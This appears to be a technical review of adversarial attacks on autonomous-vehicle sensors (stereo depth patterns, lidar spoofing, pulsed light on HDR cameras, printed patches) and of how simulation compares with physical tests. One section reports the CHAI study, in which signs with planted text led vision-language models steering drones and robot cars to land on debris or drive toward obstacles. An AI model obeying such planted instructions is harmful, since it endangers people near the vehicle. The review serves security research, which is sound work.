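Sorokin and colleagues tested lane-keeping in three simulators. On average, fewer than half of the failures found in one simulator also occurred in both of the others, so they searched for failures in two simulators at once. This doubles the number of simulated drives, but it helps avoid using the whole search to refine a test that depends on one simulator's peculiarities.

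Searching for failures that occur in more than one simulator helps a developer avoid false alarms, but it can miss attacks that would work on a real car. Suppose a patch makes the car run a stop sign in CARLA but not in another simulator. The search will discard the patch, even though CARLA may render its colours more accurately. It is safer to print the patch and test it with a real camera.

### Repeated runs of one simulator

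Simulators don't always repeat a test exactly, although exact repetition is one of the main attractions of simulation. Software engineers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same software and scenario. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) studied how often this happens in *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments*. One-third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to the summary in *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). Causes included bugs in the simulator and the use of its rendering engine, according to the same summary.

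*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports lower figures, with 1% to 5% of test cases flaky, depending on the definition of a failure. Shen and colleagues considered their simulated results stable enough to record only one simulated drive for comparison with 20 physical ones. Because these teams used different scenarios and criteria, the figures don't contradict each other, but they do show that testers have to measure repeatability for their own set-up.

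*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists several sources of the variation: the physics engine, rounding in calculations, the order in which the computer handles events, image processing, the varying speed of the neural network and delays in communication. For example, if the detector takes slightly longer than usual to process one picture, the virtual car will have moved a little further when the next picture arrives. A patch that works only at certain distances may then fail to hide the object in that picture. If that one detection is enough for the system to keep tracking the object, the car stops, but it may not stop in the next run.

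Some of the variation is hard to trace. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) notes that CARLA doesn't record how many of the requested pedestrians and vehicles it actually placed in the scene. Two runs with the same settings can therefore contain different traffic without the testers noticing.

Testers can make the simulator wait for the driving software before each step, which removes the differences in timing. But a slow detector then gets all the time it needs, so the test can't reveal an attack that works by delaying the computation.

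Some variation between runs is reasonable, since real approaches to a stop sign differ too, and Wang and colleagues deliberately changed the car's starting position from run to run. Flakiness, however, adds variation that nobody chose and that need not resemble anything on a road. It also makes single runs unreliable. A car that fails one run in five on average under a given attack still has a 33% chance of passing five runs in a row.

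The usual response is to discard flaky tests, as the 2022 study did. This is understandable in an automated build process, where flaky tests can block a release without revealing a fault in the software (*SensoDat*, 2024). *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) investigates whether machine learning can identify flaky tests with fewer repeated runs. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that tests on which two simulators agree are also likely to be less flaky.

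Discarding scenarios with mixed results is a bad policy for adversarial tests. Whether the tracker keeps the sign in such a scenario may depend on a few frames, and a slightly better patch could turn occasional failures into regular ones. Testers should repeat the scenario many times, with the patch and with an unaltered sign, and report both failure rates. If the car sometimes runs the unaltered sign too, the difference between the rates shows how much the patch contributes.

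## Tests on physical sensors and robots

A driving simulator computes the image a camera would record if the camera behaved as the simulator's developers expected. Real sensors also have calibration errors, timing circuits and processing software that their makers keep secret, and an attacker can exploit any of these. Experiments on real hardware can therefore reveal weaknesses that don't appear in a simulator that leaves out the relevant physics.

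Early physical experiments, from 2016 to 2018, mostly used printed images and road signs with stickers. Researchers wanted to know whether a computed pattern would still work after a printer and a camera had altered it. The A4 signs of Lu and colleagues stopped working at 1.5 metres, but later physical attacks succeeded.

Those attackers needed the camera to reproduce their pattern faithfully. More recent attacks make the sensor itself measure the scene wrongly.

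### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera takes two pictures side by side and estimates distance from the differences between them. A nearby object appears in clearly different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one in almost the same position. If the positions differ by d pixels, the distance D is:

D = fB / d

Here f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the two lenses. To find d, the software takes a small area of the left picture and looks for the most similar area in the right one.

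If the object has a repeating pattern, several areas match about equally well. Suppose that f is 700 pixels, B is 12 centimetres and a car is 7 metres away, so the correct shift is 12 pixels. If stripes on the back of the car repeat every 4 pixels, shifts of 8 and 16 pixels also match. The software may then place the car at 10.5 or 5.25 metres.

In *Illusion of Depth* (2026), Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues showed that an attacker can control this error precisely with simple repeating patterns. They traced the weakness to how stereo cameras divide a scene into pixels and to the calibration the software needs to line up the two pictures. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, the patterns made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. The team also tested another commercial camera, two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks and a model that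 combines stereo pictures with lidar. The neural networks had a similar weakness, although the team had not optimised the patterns against them.

In a driving test, an attack lasting half a second triggered emergency braking in a popular automated-driving system. According to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, which made the system underestimate the distance to part of it. They used the CARLA simulator to show that the attack is feasible at up to 40 kilometres per hour.

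In the reported braking test, an obstacle that seemed too close made the car stop suddenly, which mainly endangers the traffic behind it. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could make the car brake too late, but the test doesn't show this.

A simulator could easily fail to reproduce the effect. If it draws both pictures with identical, perfectly aligned virtual cameras, there is no calibration error, and rounding in the graphics may decide which of several equally good matches the software picks. The simulated car could then get the distance right when the real one gets it wrong, or the reverse.

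Other work on stereo cameras shows that the effect of a repeating pattern depends on how it is applied. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes earlier attacks that covered a whole digital image with repeating noise. In its own test of a simple repeating pattern confined to a patch, the software still estimated 7.1 metres for a true distance of 7. One likely reason is that the patch's edges match in only one position, which helps the software find the right shift. *DepthVanish* reports that leaving regular gaps between the repeated textures made the patches much more effective. The simple patch's failure seems to conflict with the success of simple patterns on the ZED2, but the two teams used different patterns and set-ups, so both findings may be correct. Neither justifies a general rule that stripes fool stereo cameras.

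*Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) reports printable patches that misled conventional matching software as well as neural networks. It contrasts them with an older attack from *DoubleStar* (2021), which created a false obstacle nearby by shining strong light into both cameras. Unlike a printed patch, that attack needed equipment at the scene, and it worked reliably only in low light.

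Stereo errors can also occur without an attacker, as Sara Rampazzi, who led the *Illusion of Depth* research, points out. Regularly spaced objects such as the bars of a fence can cause them. Long test drives therefore have some chance of revealing this weakness, but not one that only a computed patch triggers.

### Laser pulses and newer lidars

A lidar sends out a laser pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns. The distance is half the distance that light travels in that time:

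D = ct / 2

Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so a one-nanosecond error in the round-trip time changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres. An attacker who fires pulses into the lidar can create false points or overwrite real ones. To make a false car appear at a chosen position, the attacker has to time each pulse very accurately and know which direction the lidar is measuring at that moment.

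For years, researchers tested lidar spoofing on only one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16. *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019) described firing laser pulses at a VLP-16 and studied the effect on Apollo's perception software. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020) reported reliably injecting up to 200 points and assumed that an attacker could choose the distance and direction of each. It cited earlier work that had demonstrated severe consequences in Apollo's simulator. Studies like these measured what an attacker could do to one lidar, expressed it as a mathematical model and applied the model to recorded scans or simulated drives.

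In *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) tested nine lidars and found that an attacker could inject a chosen pattern, as earlier studies had assumed, only on the VLP-16. Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, so an attacker can't predict when to fire. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, sending pairs of pulses and checking the interval between the echoes. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop lidars from interfering with each other, but the features also block attacks that depend on precise timing.

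The older studies had also underestimated attackers. With better optics and electronics, Sato and colleagues injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16, 30 times the number usually assumed. An attacker with this many points doesn't need to find a weakness in the object detector, because the false points can form the shape of a car. The team also developed a removal attack that doesn't require knowing the lidar's timing. It could hide five cars by flooding the sensor with rapid pulses, which replace the real echoes with random points.

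An engineer who applied the old model to a newer lidar would have worried about chosen patterns that an attacker couldn't produce and overlooked the removal attack. The old models also left out the inaccuracy of real spoofing, which Sato and colleagues say can significantly bias the results. Physical testing was also at fault, because it had covered only one lidar.

These experiments mostly used stationary or slow targets. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026), a study of malicious software hidden inside lidars, still describes external spoofing as hard to sustain against a moving vehicle because of the aiming and timing it requires. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a roadside device to overcome this difficulty and presented it in February 2025 in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. The device detects the infrared light that the lidar emits and turns to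 follow the lidar from up to 110 metres away. At that range, an aiming error of a twentieth of a degree moves the beam by about 10 centimetres, roughly the width of the beam.

| Experiment | Lidar | Top speed | Driving software in control? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Livox Horizon, newer | 60 km/h | No | Attack success rate of at least 96% between 70 and 20 m |
| Hide a pedestrian | Hesai AT128, with fingerprinting | 60 km/h | No | 100% beyond 40 m, 50% between 20 and 30 m |
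| Inject a false wall | Velodyne VLP-32c, older | 60 km/h | No | About 1,000 false points between 20 and 30 m |
| Hide an inflatable car | Velodyne VLP-32c, older | 5 km/h | Yes | Vehicle drove into the inflatable car |
| Inject a false wall | Velodyne VLP-32c, older | 15 km/h | Yes | Vehicle stopped and stayed there during the attack |

In the first row, the detector found the pedestrian in every scan between 20 and 30 metres without the attack, so the attack caused the misses. The car takes three seconds to drive from 70 to 20 metres, and Sato and colleagues give 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 kilometres per hour, excluding reaction time.

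The second row is less convincing at close range. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49% of cases without an attack, so it missed 51%. If the attack success rate is the share of scans without a detection, the reported 50% is no higher than expected with the device switched off. The researchers attribute the low success rate to their device sometimes failing to pick up the lidar's light.

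In the slow drives, the Autoware driving software controlled a test vehicle on a private road at night. Without the attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres before the inflatable car. These drives show that missing or false lidar points can determine how the whole vehicle behaves. But no experiment combined a newer lidar, high speed and control by driving software, so the claim that a robotaxi would crash at 60 kilometres per hour depends on combining results from different vehicles. Sato and colleagues think such a crash is very likely feasible, but acknowledge that commercial operators may have their own countermeasures.

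Beam width had a large effect. With a single narrow beam at 60 kilometres per hour, the attack removed 61% of the pedestrian's points between 20 and 30 metres, compared with 97% with the full device. Hiding the pedestrian from the detector seems to require removing at least 95% of the points. A simulation that assumes every pulse reaches the lidar would not show this difference.

An attacker can also mislead a robot about its own position. Many robots locate themselves by matching each lidar scan to a map or to earlier scans, so false points can shift the estimated position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a robot travelling a long distance. Conventional spoofing often fails in cities and buildings because they contain many distinctive real surfaces to match. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) succeeds more often in such places by changing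 the false points over time. The paper also shows that a robot can detect the attack by comparing its lidar position with an estimate from its motion sensors, which the attacker's laser doesn't affect.

Detecting a removal attack may be fairly easy, because the random points don't look like an ordinary scan. Sato and colleagues suggest that the car then slow down. Recovering the lost scene is harder, because the individual false points look just like real ones. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the remaining data as almost random noise, so it starts from the full signal that the sensor records before the lidar reduces it to points.

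### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging to show bright and dark areas in one picture. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them. Short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and long ones collect enough light in dark areas. The software assumes that the lighting stays the same across the exposures.

Suppose a camera takes exposures of 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds, and one part of the scene supplies 2 units of light per millisecond. The three readings are 1.6, 12.5 and 100 units, and dividing each by its exposure time gives the same brightness, 2. If a flash adds 100 units while only the long exposure is running, that exposure indicates a brightness of 4 while the others still indicate 2. A stronger flash could saturate the long exposure. The software might then discard it and rely on the short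 ones, which capture little light from the dark areas. The extra light could therefore make the final picture darker.

In *Lights, Camera, Attack* (2026), Domeke, Kühr and colleagues aimed pulsed light at seven cameras from two metres away in a dim room. To separate the effects of timing and brightness, they repeated the test with continuous light and with randomly timed flashes. The table shows the share of frames that were at least 80% darker under attack than in each comparison recording.

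| Camera | Compared with continuous light | Compared with random flashes |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
| Wyze Battery Cam Pro | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera, without HDR | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera and Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

The Wyze security camera gives the clearest evidence that timing matters. Its automatic low-visibility response, which turns on a spotlight or infrared lamp, started in all ten trials under attack and in none of the ten trials with either of the other two lights. By the zero-failure bound, the true activation rate is at least 74% under attack and at most 26% with either of the other lights.

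The evidence that HDR is responsible is weaker. The HQ Camera took single exposures, yet 27% to 30% of its frames, depending on the comparison, were at least 50% darker under attack, so pulsed light can evidently disturb a camera in other ways too. Only the most severe darkening was largely confined to cameras that merge exposures or may do so.

Domeke and colleagues also simulated the attack, then varied the same conditions with two physical cameras. In the table below, the simulated figures are percentage changes in brightness, and the physical figures are median changes in units of image brightness. A negative number means a darker picture.

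| Change in conditions | Simulated camera | iPhone 16 Pro | Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light source moved from 2 to 8 m | Effect weakens | +60.6 to +12.6 | +2.8 to +0.4 |
| Light aimed 30° off target | Effect weakens | +60.6 to +14.7 | +2.8 to +0.5 |
| Surroundings changed from dark to bright | −54.6% to +2.4% | +60.4 to −4.5 | +6.0 to −0.1 |
| Source power raised in steps | −15.1% to −80.2%, steadily darker | +39.2, +52.6, +32.9 | +2.2, +0.7, +2.6 |

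The simulation correctly predicted that the attack would be strongest at close range, on target and in the dark. It was much less reliable about what the attack does to the picture. The simulated camera recorded darker pictures at night, while the typical picture from both physical cameras became brighter. More power steadily strengthened the simulated effect but had no consistent influence on the physical cameras. (The median hides part of the iPhone's response, which included both very dark frames and bright ones.)

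The team then tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software OpenPilot, in a parked car. The light source stood three metres in front of the camera. OpenPilot normally displayed a green path, or a red one when an object stood in the way. Under attack, it displayed neither. The experiment didn't show why. The software may have detected that the camera image was unusable, in which case displaying no path would be reasonable, or its planning may have failed.

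The recorded pictures are inconclusive. In 23% of frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% less bright than it should have been, and its contrast with the background fell by up to 90.8%. But a pedestrian and a speed-limit sign became brighter, and the pedestrian's contrast increased. Some pictures also contained a dark horizontal band. Flashing light can produce such bands in any camera that reads out its image row by row, so they may be unrelated to merged exposures. Domeke and colleagues do not claim that the attack defeated object detection or vehicle control.

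### Written instructions for drones and robot cars

Drones and robots that use vision-language models can also be vulnerable to ordinary text. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed signs with misleading instructions in the model's view. The attacker knew the instructions that the robot's developers had given the model, and could send it pictures and read its answers, but had no access to its parameters. A second language model generated wordings for the signs, and a search program chose among them and adjusted the colours.

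The team tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and the open model InternVL2.5 8B, both from 2024. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The first three rows use pictures that the team did not use to design the signs.

| Task | Pictures | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone chooses a roof for an emergency landing | Simulated | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
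| Car chooses its next manoeuvre | Real street photographs with a digital sign | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Drone looks for a police car | Simulated | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Small robot car faces an obstacle, with the sign on the obstacle | Photographs of printed signs | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Small robot car faces an obstacle, with the sign beside it | Photographs of printed signs | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

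On the pictures used to design the signs, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer in 72.8% of landing decisions, 81.8% of driving decisions and 92.0% of searches for the police car. (The paper's introduction gives a maximum of 95.5% for the search task.) The signs worked almost as well on new pictures. A sign designed for a single landing picture did better on that picture (84.4%) but much worse on new ones (48.4%).

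The team also tested the drone landing in a closed loop in AirSim, a drone simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When there was a sign on the other roof, which was covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92% of runs. Every run repeated the same planned flight in one scene, so the 92% rate applies only to that scene.

In the robot-car test, the team put another small car in front of the robot, printed the signs and photographed the scene with the robot's camera under different lighting. The percentages are the share of photographs for which the model output a command to proceed, so they are component-level results, not collision rates. In one answer, GPT-4o wrote that moving forward could cause a collision but then cited the sign as a reason to go ahead, which shows that recognising an obstacle is little protection if the model gives more weight to the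 sign.

Printed signs had success rates similar to those of digital signs, but the tasks differed, so we can't calculate how much success was lost in printing. The similarity is plausible because manufacturers design printers and cameras to keep text readable, whereas a computed patch may depend on small differences in colour. A simulator with modest graphics may therefore be good enough to find many attacks that use text.

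Testing in simulation won't always be enough, because a sign's colours can affect whether an attack succeeds. In the landing task, the best wording in plain colours succeeded with GPT-4o in 25.5% of cases, compared with 72.8% after the search had also adjusted the colours. A simulator that reproduces colours badly could miss part of that difference. Newer models may also respond differently to signs, so the percentages from 2024 models are not estimates for current ones.

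Ignoring all text would stop these attacks but make a vehicle less useful. Road workers sometimes give instructions on handheld signs, and Burbano and colleagues mention videos in which automated cars have trouble interpreting these signs. They argue that a robot should decide whether an instruction suits its surroundings and task.

### The limits of single demonstrations

One successful attack on a physical device proves that that device has the weakness. Estimating how many devices share it, or how often an attacker would succeed in traffic, requires a different kind of experiment. Researchers usually choose conditions that favour the attack, such as low light, a straight road or a short distance. They are also more likely to publish attacks that work. The published success rates are therefore not a random sample of what attackers would achieve.

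The pulsed-light tests covered seven camera models but didn't measure how much the response varies between two cameras of the same model. This variation could matter more for stereo cameras, because their weakness depends partly on calibration, which differs from camera to camera. A pattern that shifts an obstacle's apparent position by 20 metres on one ZED2 may produce a different error on another. If so, an attacker would find it harder to prepare one pattern for a whole fleet, but a manufacturer that tested only one camera could miss the worst case.

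The choice of driving software also limits these tests. Apollo, Autoware and OpenPilot are open to researchers, but a robotaxi may use other detectors, more sensors and undisclosed checks. An additional sensor helps only where it measures the same thing as the sensor under attack. A radar may still detect a pedestrian when pulsed light has ruined the camera image, but it can't read a traffic light. A lidar could correct a false stereo distance, although *Illusion of Depth* also targets a model that combines stereo and lidar.

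### Adding known effects to a simulator

Supporters of simulation can reply that developers can add a sensor effect to their simulator once someone discovers it, as researchers already do. Bhupathiraju and colleagues simulated the stereo attack in CARLA to study driving at higher speeds. Sato and colleagues built mathematical models from their measurements of real lidars, which let them test three types of detector trained on five datasets. Running all these tests on a track would have taken far longer.

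Simulation can also help with defences. Domeke and colleagues developed a filter that discards an exposure whose brightness is inconsistent with the expected value. They couldn't install it in commercial cameras, so they built their own HDR program and tested the filter there on 756 simulated cases. The filter found the corrupted exposure every time and reduced the median brightness error from 60.5% to 12.6%. However, the simulated attack always corrupted only the long exposure, and the filter could discard only one, so the perfect detection rate doesn't cover a flash that affects two exposures. The unoptimised filter also took 109 milliseconds per picture, more than three times the interval between frames at 30 frames per second.

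Adding an effect to a simulator requires knowing how the sensor responds to it, which is often a trade secret. The same pulsed light darkened one camera's picture, brightened another's and reduced local contrast in a third. An outside researcher can't predict these responses without the manufacturers' merging software. A car manufacturer can demand details from its suppliers or measure its own cameras, but it would have to repeat the work when the hardware changes, as the move from the VLP-16 to newer lidars showed.

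A more basic problem is that simulators leave out physical effects their designers don't know about. *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes attacks that use electromagnetic interference instead of laser light. The interference reaches a lidar's receiving circuit, monitoring sensors and beam-steering parts, even in devices that have undergone strict electromagnetic compatibility testing. A simulator that calculates only the paths of laser pulses doesn't model any of these parts, so it can't reveal the attack.

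Physical testing doesn't guarantee that researchers will find weaknesses either. Researchers found these attacks because they understood how the sensors work and designed experiments around specific assumptions. Engineers already knew that flickering LED lamps can spoil merged exposures, and earlier digital attacks had exploited repeating patterns in stereo images. Someone who knew this could have looked for both weaknesses in a sufficiently detailed simulator.

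A developer can avoid modelling some of the secret processing by connecting the simulator to the real hardware. For a camera, the simulator would generate the separate exposures, including the flash, and feed them to the physical image processor that merges them in the car. This hardware-in-the-loop test would include the manufacturer's actual software, but it would skip the step where the sensor turns light into numbers, so testing interference with the sensor's circuits would still require the sensor itself.

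## The same tests in simulation and on real vehicles

Testing the same scenario in simulation and in reality can show whether a simulator would have revealed a weakness. Attacks on physical sensors alone show only that the weakness exists. Each paired test requires a physical run, so the experiments are small, and some of the most detailed ones involve no attacker.

### Simulated failures on a test track

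In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a simulator to choose scenarios for a full-size car. The car, a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo 3.5, turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The team scanned a test site in California and rebuilt it in SVL (then called LGSVL), the simulator that Wang and colleagues later used for their stop signs. The road layout, the map, the driving software and the pedestrian's planned movements were the same in both settings, but the sensor data, the computer and the vehicle's physics differed. On the track, someone also had to start the pedestrian dummy by hand when a countdown ended.

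A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The car's front bumper is 2.1 metres from its centre. The team simulated 1,294 cases with different timings and found that 2% were unsafe. They then tested seven of the cases on the track.

| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
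| Safe, but with timings close to those of unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with timings far from those of unsafe cases | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Simulated failures recurred in 62.5% of their track runs, and simulated passes held in 93.3% of theirs. One of the five recurring failures was a collision with the dummy.

The simulator was clearly useful for finding failures. By starting from simulated failures, the team found five failures in eight runs on the track. If 2% of randomly chosen cases were unsafe on the track, as in simulation, the team would have needed about 50 runs to find one. That would have taken eight people two days, since they needed half a day to set up the track and another half-day for about 25 runs.

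There is less evidence about tests that were passed in simulation. One of the 15 track runs was unsafe, so the true rate of unsafe runs could be as high as 28% (the 95% upper bound, if the runs are independent). In the case that failed, the simulated car had stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian. On the track, the car came within 1.94 metres in the first run and about 6 metres in the other two, so a team that drove this case only once could easily have recorded a pass.

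The experiment's transfer rate is also a poor guide to whether an adversarial patch will work both in simulation and on a real vehicle, because a patch acts on perception and the rate mostly reflects planning errors. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the six unsafe runs to planning, because Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and overtaking. They attributed another to a wrong prediction of where the pedestrian would walk. Only the collision appeared to come from perception, which missed the pedestrian for at least a second.

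Imprecise staging explains only part of the disagreement. Fremont and colleagues measured the pedestrian's actual movements in four track runs and simulated each run five times with those movements. At the moment of greatest difference, the real and simulated drives still differed by 5 to 11 on a measure that combines metres and seconds, while repeated simulations of the same run differed from each other by only 1 to 4. They concluded that their simulator was good enough to select track tests but not to derive guarantees about the real car.

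### An attacked model car and its virtual copy

*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) included adversarial inputs in its tests of a physical and a simulated car. The team drove a Donkey Car, a 1:16 scale model, around an 11-metre indoor track and built a virtual copy of the car and track. The two setups had the same speed, road and camera settings but different steering networks, because the team trained each of three designs once on simulated pictures and once on real ones.

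The cars drove single laps while software altered their camera images. On some laps the software applied ordinary corruptions, such as blur, fog or a change in brightness, and on others it added an adversarial pattern designed to make the car steer to one side. The team scored each lap by whether the car left the road, whether it recovered and how early it failed.

| Alteration | Pairs of laps | Equally severe | Worse in simulation | Worse in reality |
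|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corruptions | 285 | 165 | 44 | 76 |
| Adversarial patterns | 36 | 20 | 16 | 0 |

Simulation tended to understate the harm from corruptions, but it overstated the harm from attacks in every pair that differed. Stocco and colleagues suggest that a fixed attack pattern is less effective on real pictures because they are noisier and more varied than a simulator's clean ones.

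Scored as pass or fail, 32 adversarial laps failed in simulation, and 22 of those also failed on the real track. The four that passed in simulation also passed on the real track. The team concluded that developers can reliably test adversarial attacks in simulation alone, but four passes are far too few to support that. By the zero-failure bound, the simulator could still miss a real failure in up to 53% of its passes. All four passes also came from one network design, Chauffeur, whose physical version completed all 12 of its attacked laps, so the experiment had almost no chance to reveal a network that passes in simulation but fails on the real track.

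The attack also skipped the steps that make physical attacks difficult. Software added the pattern after the camera had taken the picture, so printing, daylight and the lens could not alter it. The team computed each pattern from the training images of the network under test, so the physical car and its virtual copy received different patterns. The results therefore compare how easily two networks can be attacked, but don't show how well a single attack works when it is moved from the simulator to a real car.

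The corruption tests give better evidence about whether a pass in simulation predicts a pass on the real track. In one of the team's analyses, 25 of the 86 configurations that passed in simulation failed on the real track. Changes in brightness, contrast and colour saturation caused much of the disagreement. With these changes, the simulated cars completed 18 of 45 laps without leaving the road, and the real cars completed 7.

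Stocco and colleagues found a way to choose which simulated passes to check that takes little effort. They ran the steering network many times on each picture, switching off random parts of the network each time, and measured how much its answers varied. Repeating only the half of the simulated passes with the most variation would have caught 21 of the 25 real failures. This rule is sensible for bad weather but offers less protection against an attacker, who may be able to search for a pattern that makes the network's answers wrong but consistent.

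### Real wheels and real pictures

In 2025, Lambertenghi and colleagues tried to identify which part of a simulation causes the disagreement. They compared software-in-the-loop, vehicle-in-the-loop, mixed reality and fully real driving, again with a small model car but without an attacker. They tested two driving systems. One was an end-to-end network, trained on real pictures, that steered by camera, and the other was a modular system that found obstacles with a lidar-type depth sensor. Both ran on the same workstation in every set-up, so differences in computing speed can't explain the results.

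The car had to pass obstacles on an easy course, on a harder one with obstacles in and just after a bend, and in a second room that was not in the network's training data. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or off the road.

| System and course | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
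| End-to-end, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy course | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation showed more failures than the real tests for the end-to-end network on the harder course. It showed fewer for the modular system on the same course and for the network in the new room. Mixed reality, which uses live sensor data, matched the real failure count in all six rows.

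The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. With identical throttle commands, it travelled 30% farther. Its turning radius was 0.98 metres in both directions, while the real car's was 1.79 metres to the left and 1.14 metres to the right. The match was much closer on right turns, and the team suspects that somebody had calibrated the virtual car on those alone.

Vehicle-in-the-loop testing removed nearly all of these errors in distance and steering because a real car did the driving, although the braking distance was about 5 centimetres too long, a larger error than in pure simulation. The end-to-end network still failed all five runs on the harder course. The outcome changed only when the network received real camera pictures. Fully simulated views of obstacles scored 0.21 for structural similarity to the real ones, and mixed-reality views scored 0.93, where 1 means identical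 structure.

A further test confirmed that perception was also responsible in the modular system. When the team replaced the sensor's estimates with the true positions of the obstacles, the car passed all eight runs both in simulation and in reality. The gap between the simulated and real paths shrank from 1.37 to 0.25 metres.

These results support prioritising realistic camera images over realistic vehicle motion when studying a patch. But they don't show that mixed reality would reproduce an attack. If the simulator draws the patch onto a real background, the patch still has simulated colours and edges. The virtual objects were also misaligned towards the sides of the image. A single virtual obstacle 1.2 metres ahead overlapped with its real counterpart by 90%, while two obstacles side by side at 1.6 metres overlapped with theirs by only 29%. Printing the patch, putting it on the track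 and simulating the other traffic would be safer.

The tests had few runs, and five runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. Lambertenghi and colleagues say their simple graphics and small car may have widened the gap. They expect similar problems, though to a different degree, with full-size vehicles and industrial simulators, but did not test either.

### How much a simulated result changes the odds

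The share of simulated passes that are also passes in reality can be misleading, because it depends on how often the car fails overall. If a car failed in 7% of all real runs, 93% of its simulated passes would also be real passes even if the simulated results were random. A fairer measure compares the real failure rate after a simulated failure with the rate after a simulated pass. The two rates would be the same if the simulator had no predictive value.

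| Experiment | Real failures after a simulated failure | Real failures after a simulated pass |
|---|---|---|
| Full-size car and pedestrian (Fremont and colleagues) | 5 of 8 | 1 of 15 |
| Model car, corruptions (Stocco and colleagues) | About 90% | 25 of 86 |
| Model car, adversarial patterns (Stocco and colleagues) | 22 of 32 | 0 of 4 |
| Model car, end-to-end, pure simulation (Lambertenghi and colleagues) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 8 |
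| Model car, modular, pure simulation (Lambertenghi and colleagues) | No simulated failures | 4 of 16 |

(The 90% is an estimate from the published totals, which differ slightly between analyses.)

In the first two rows, a simulated failure made a real one more likely, by a factor of about nine in the first experiment and three in the second. The end-to-end network in the fourth row failed in reality only where it had passed in simulation. That row covers just three courses, so it may not be typical, but it shows that a simulated failure doesn't always make a real one more likely.

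The repeated runs also can't replace varied tests, because the modular car's four failures on one course are mostly evidence about that course. None of these experiments used randomly sampled real scenarios, which the estimators that combine simulated and real runs require.

### Patches on datasets, in a simulator and in print

Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, tested their attack in three settings. They computed a patch using two detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and also tested it on SSD, which they had not used to design it. On recorded images from two public collections, they compared it with a plain grey patch, which shows how much harm comes from just covering part of an object.

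Replacing the grey patch with the adversarial one lowered the three detectors' average precision from 54% to 28% on the first collection and from 44% to 23% on the second. The attack also transferred to SSD, whose score on the first collection fell from 57% to 32%.

The team then rendered patches onto trucks in CARLA and fed pictures from several viewpoints to the detector. For the physical test, it printed patches and photographed them with vehicles and people, outdoors and indoors. It published example pictures for both settings, but no success rates. The pictures show that the attack can survive rendering and printing in at least some views. Zhu and colleagues say physical success rates were high, but without figures nobody can tell how much the patch weakened at each step, or whether CARLA overstated or understated its effect. The simulated test was also open-loop.

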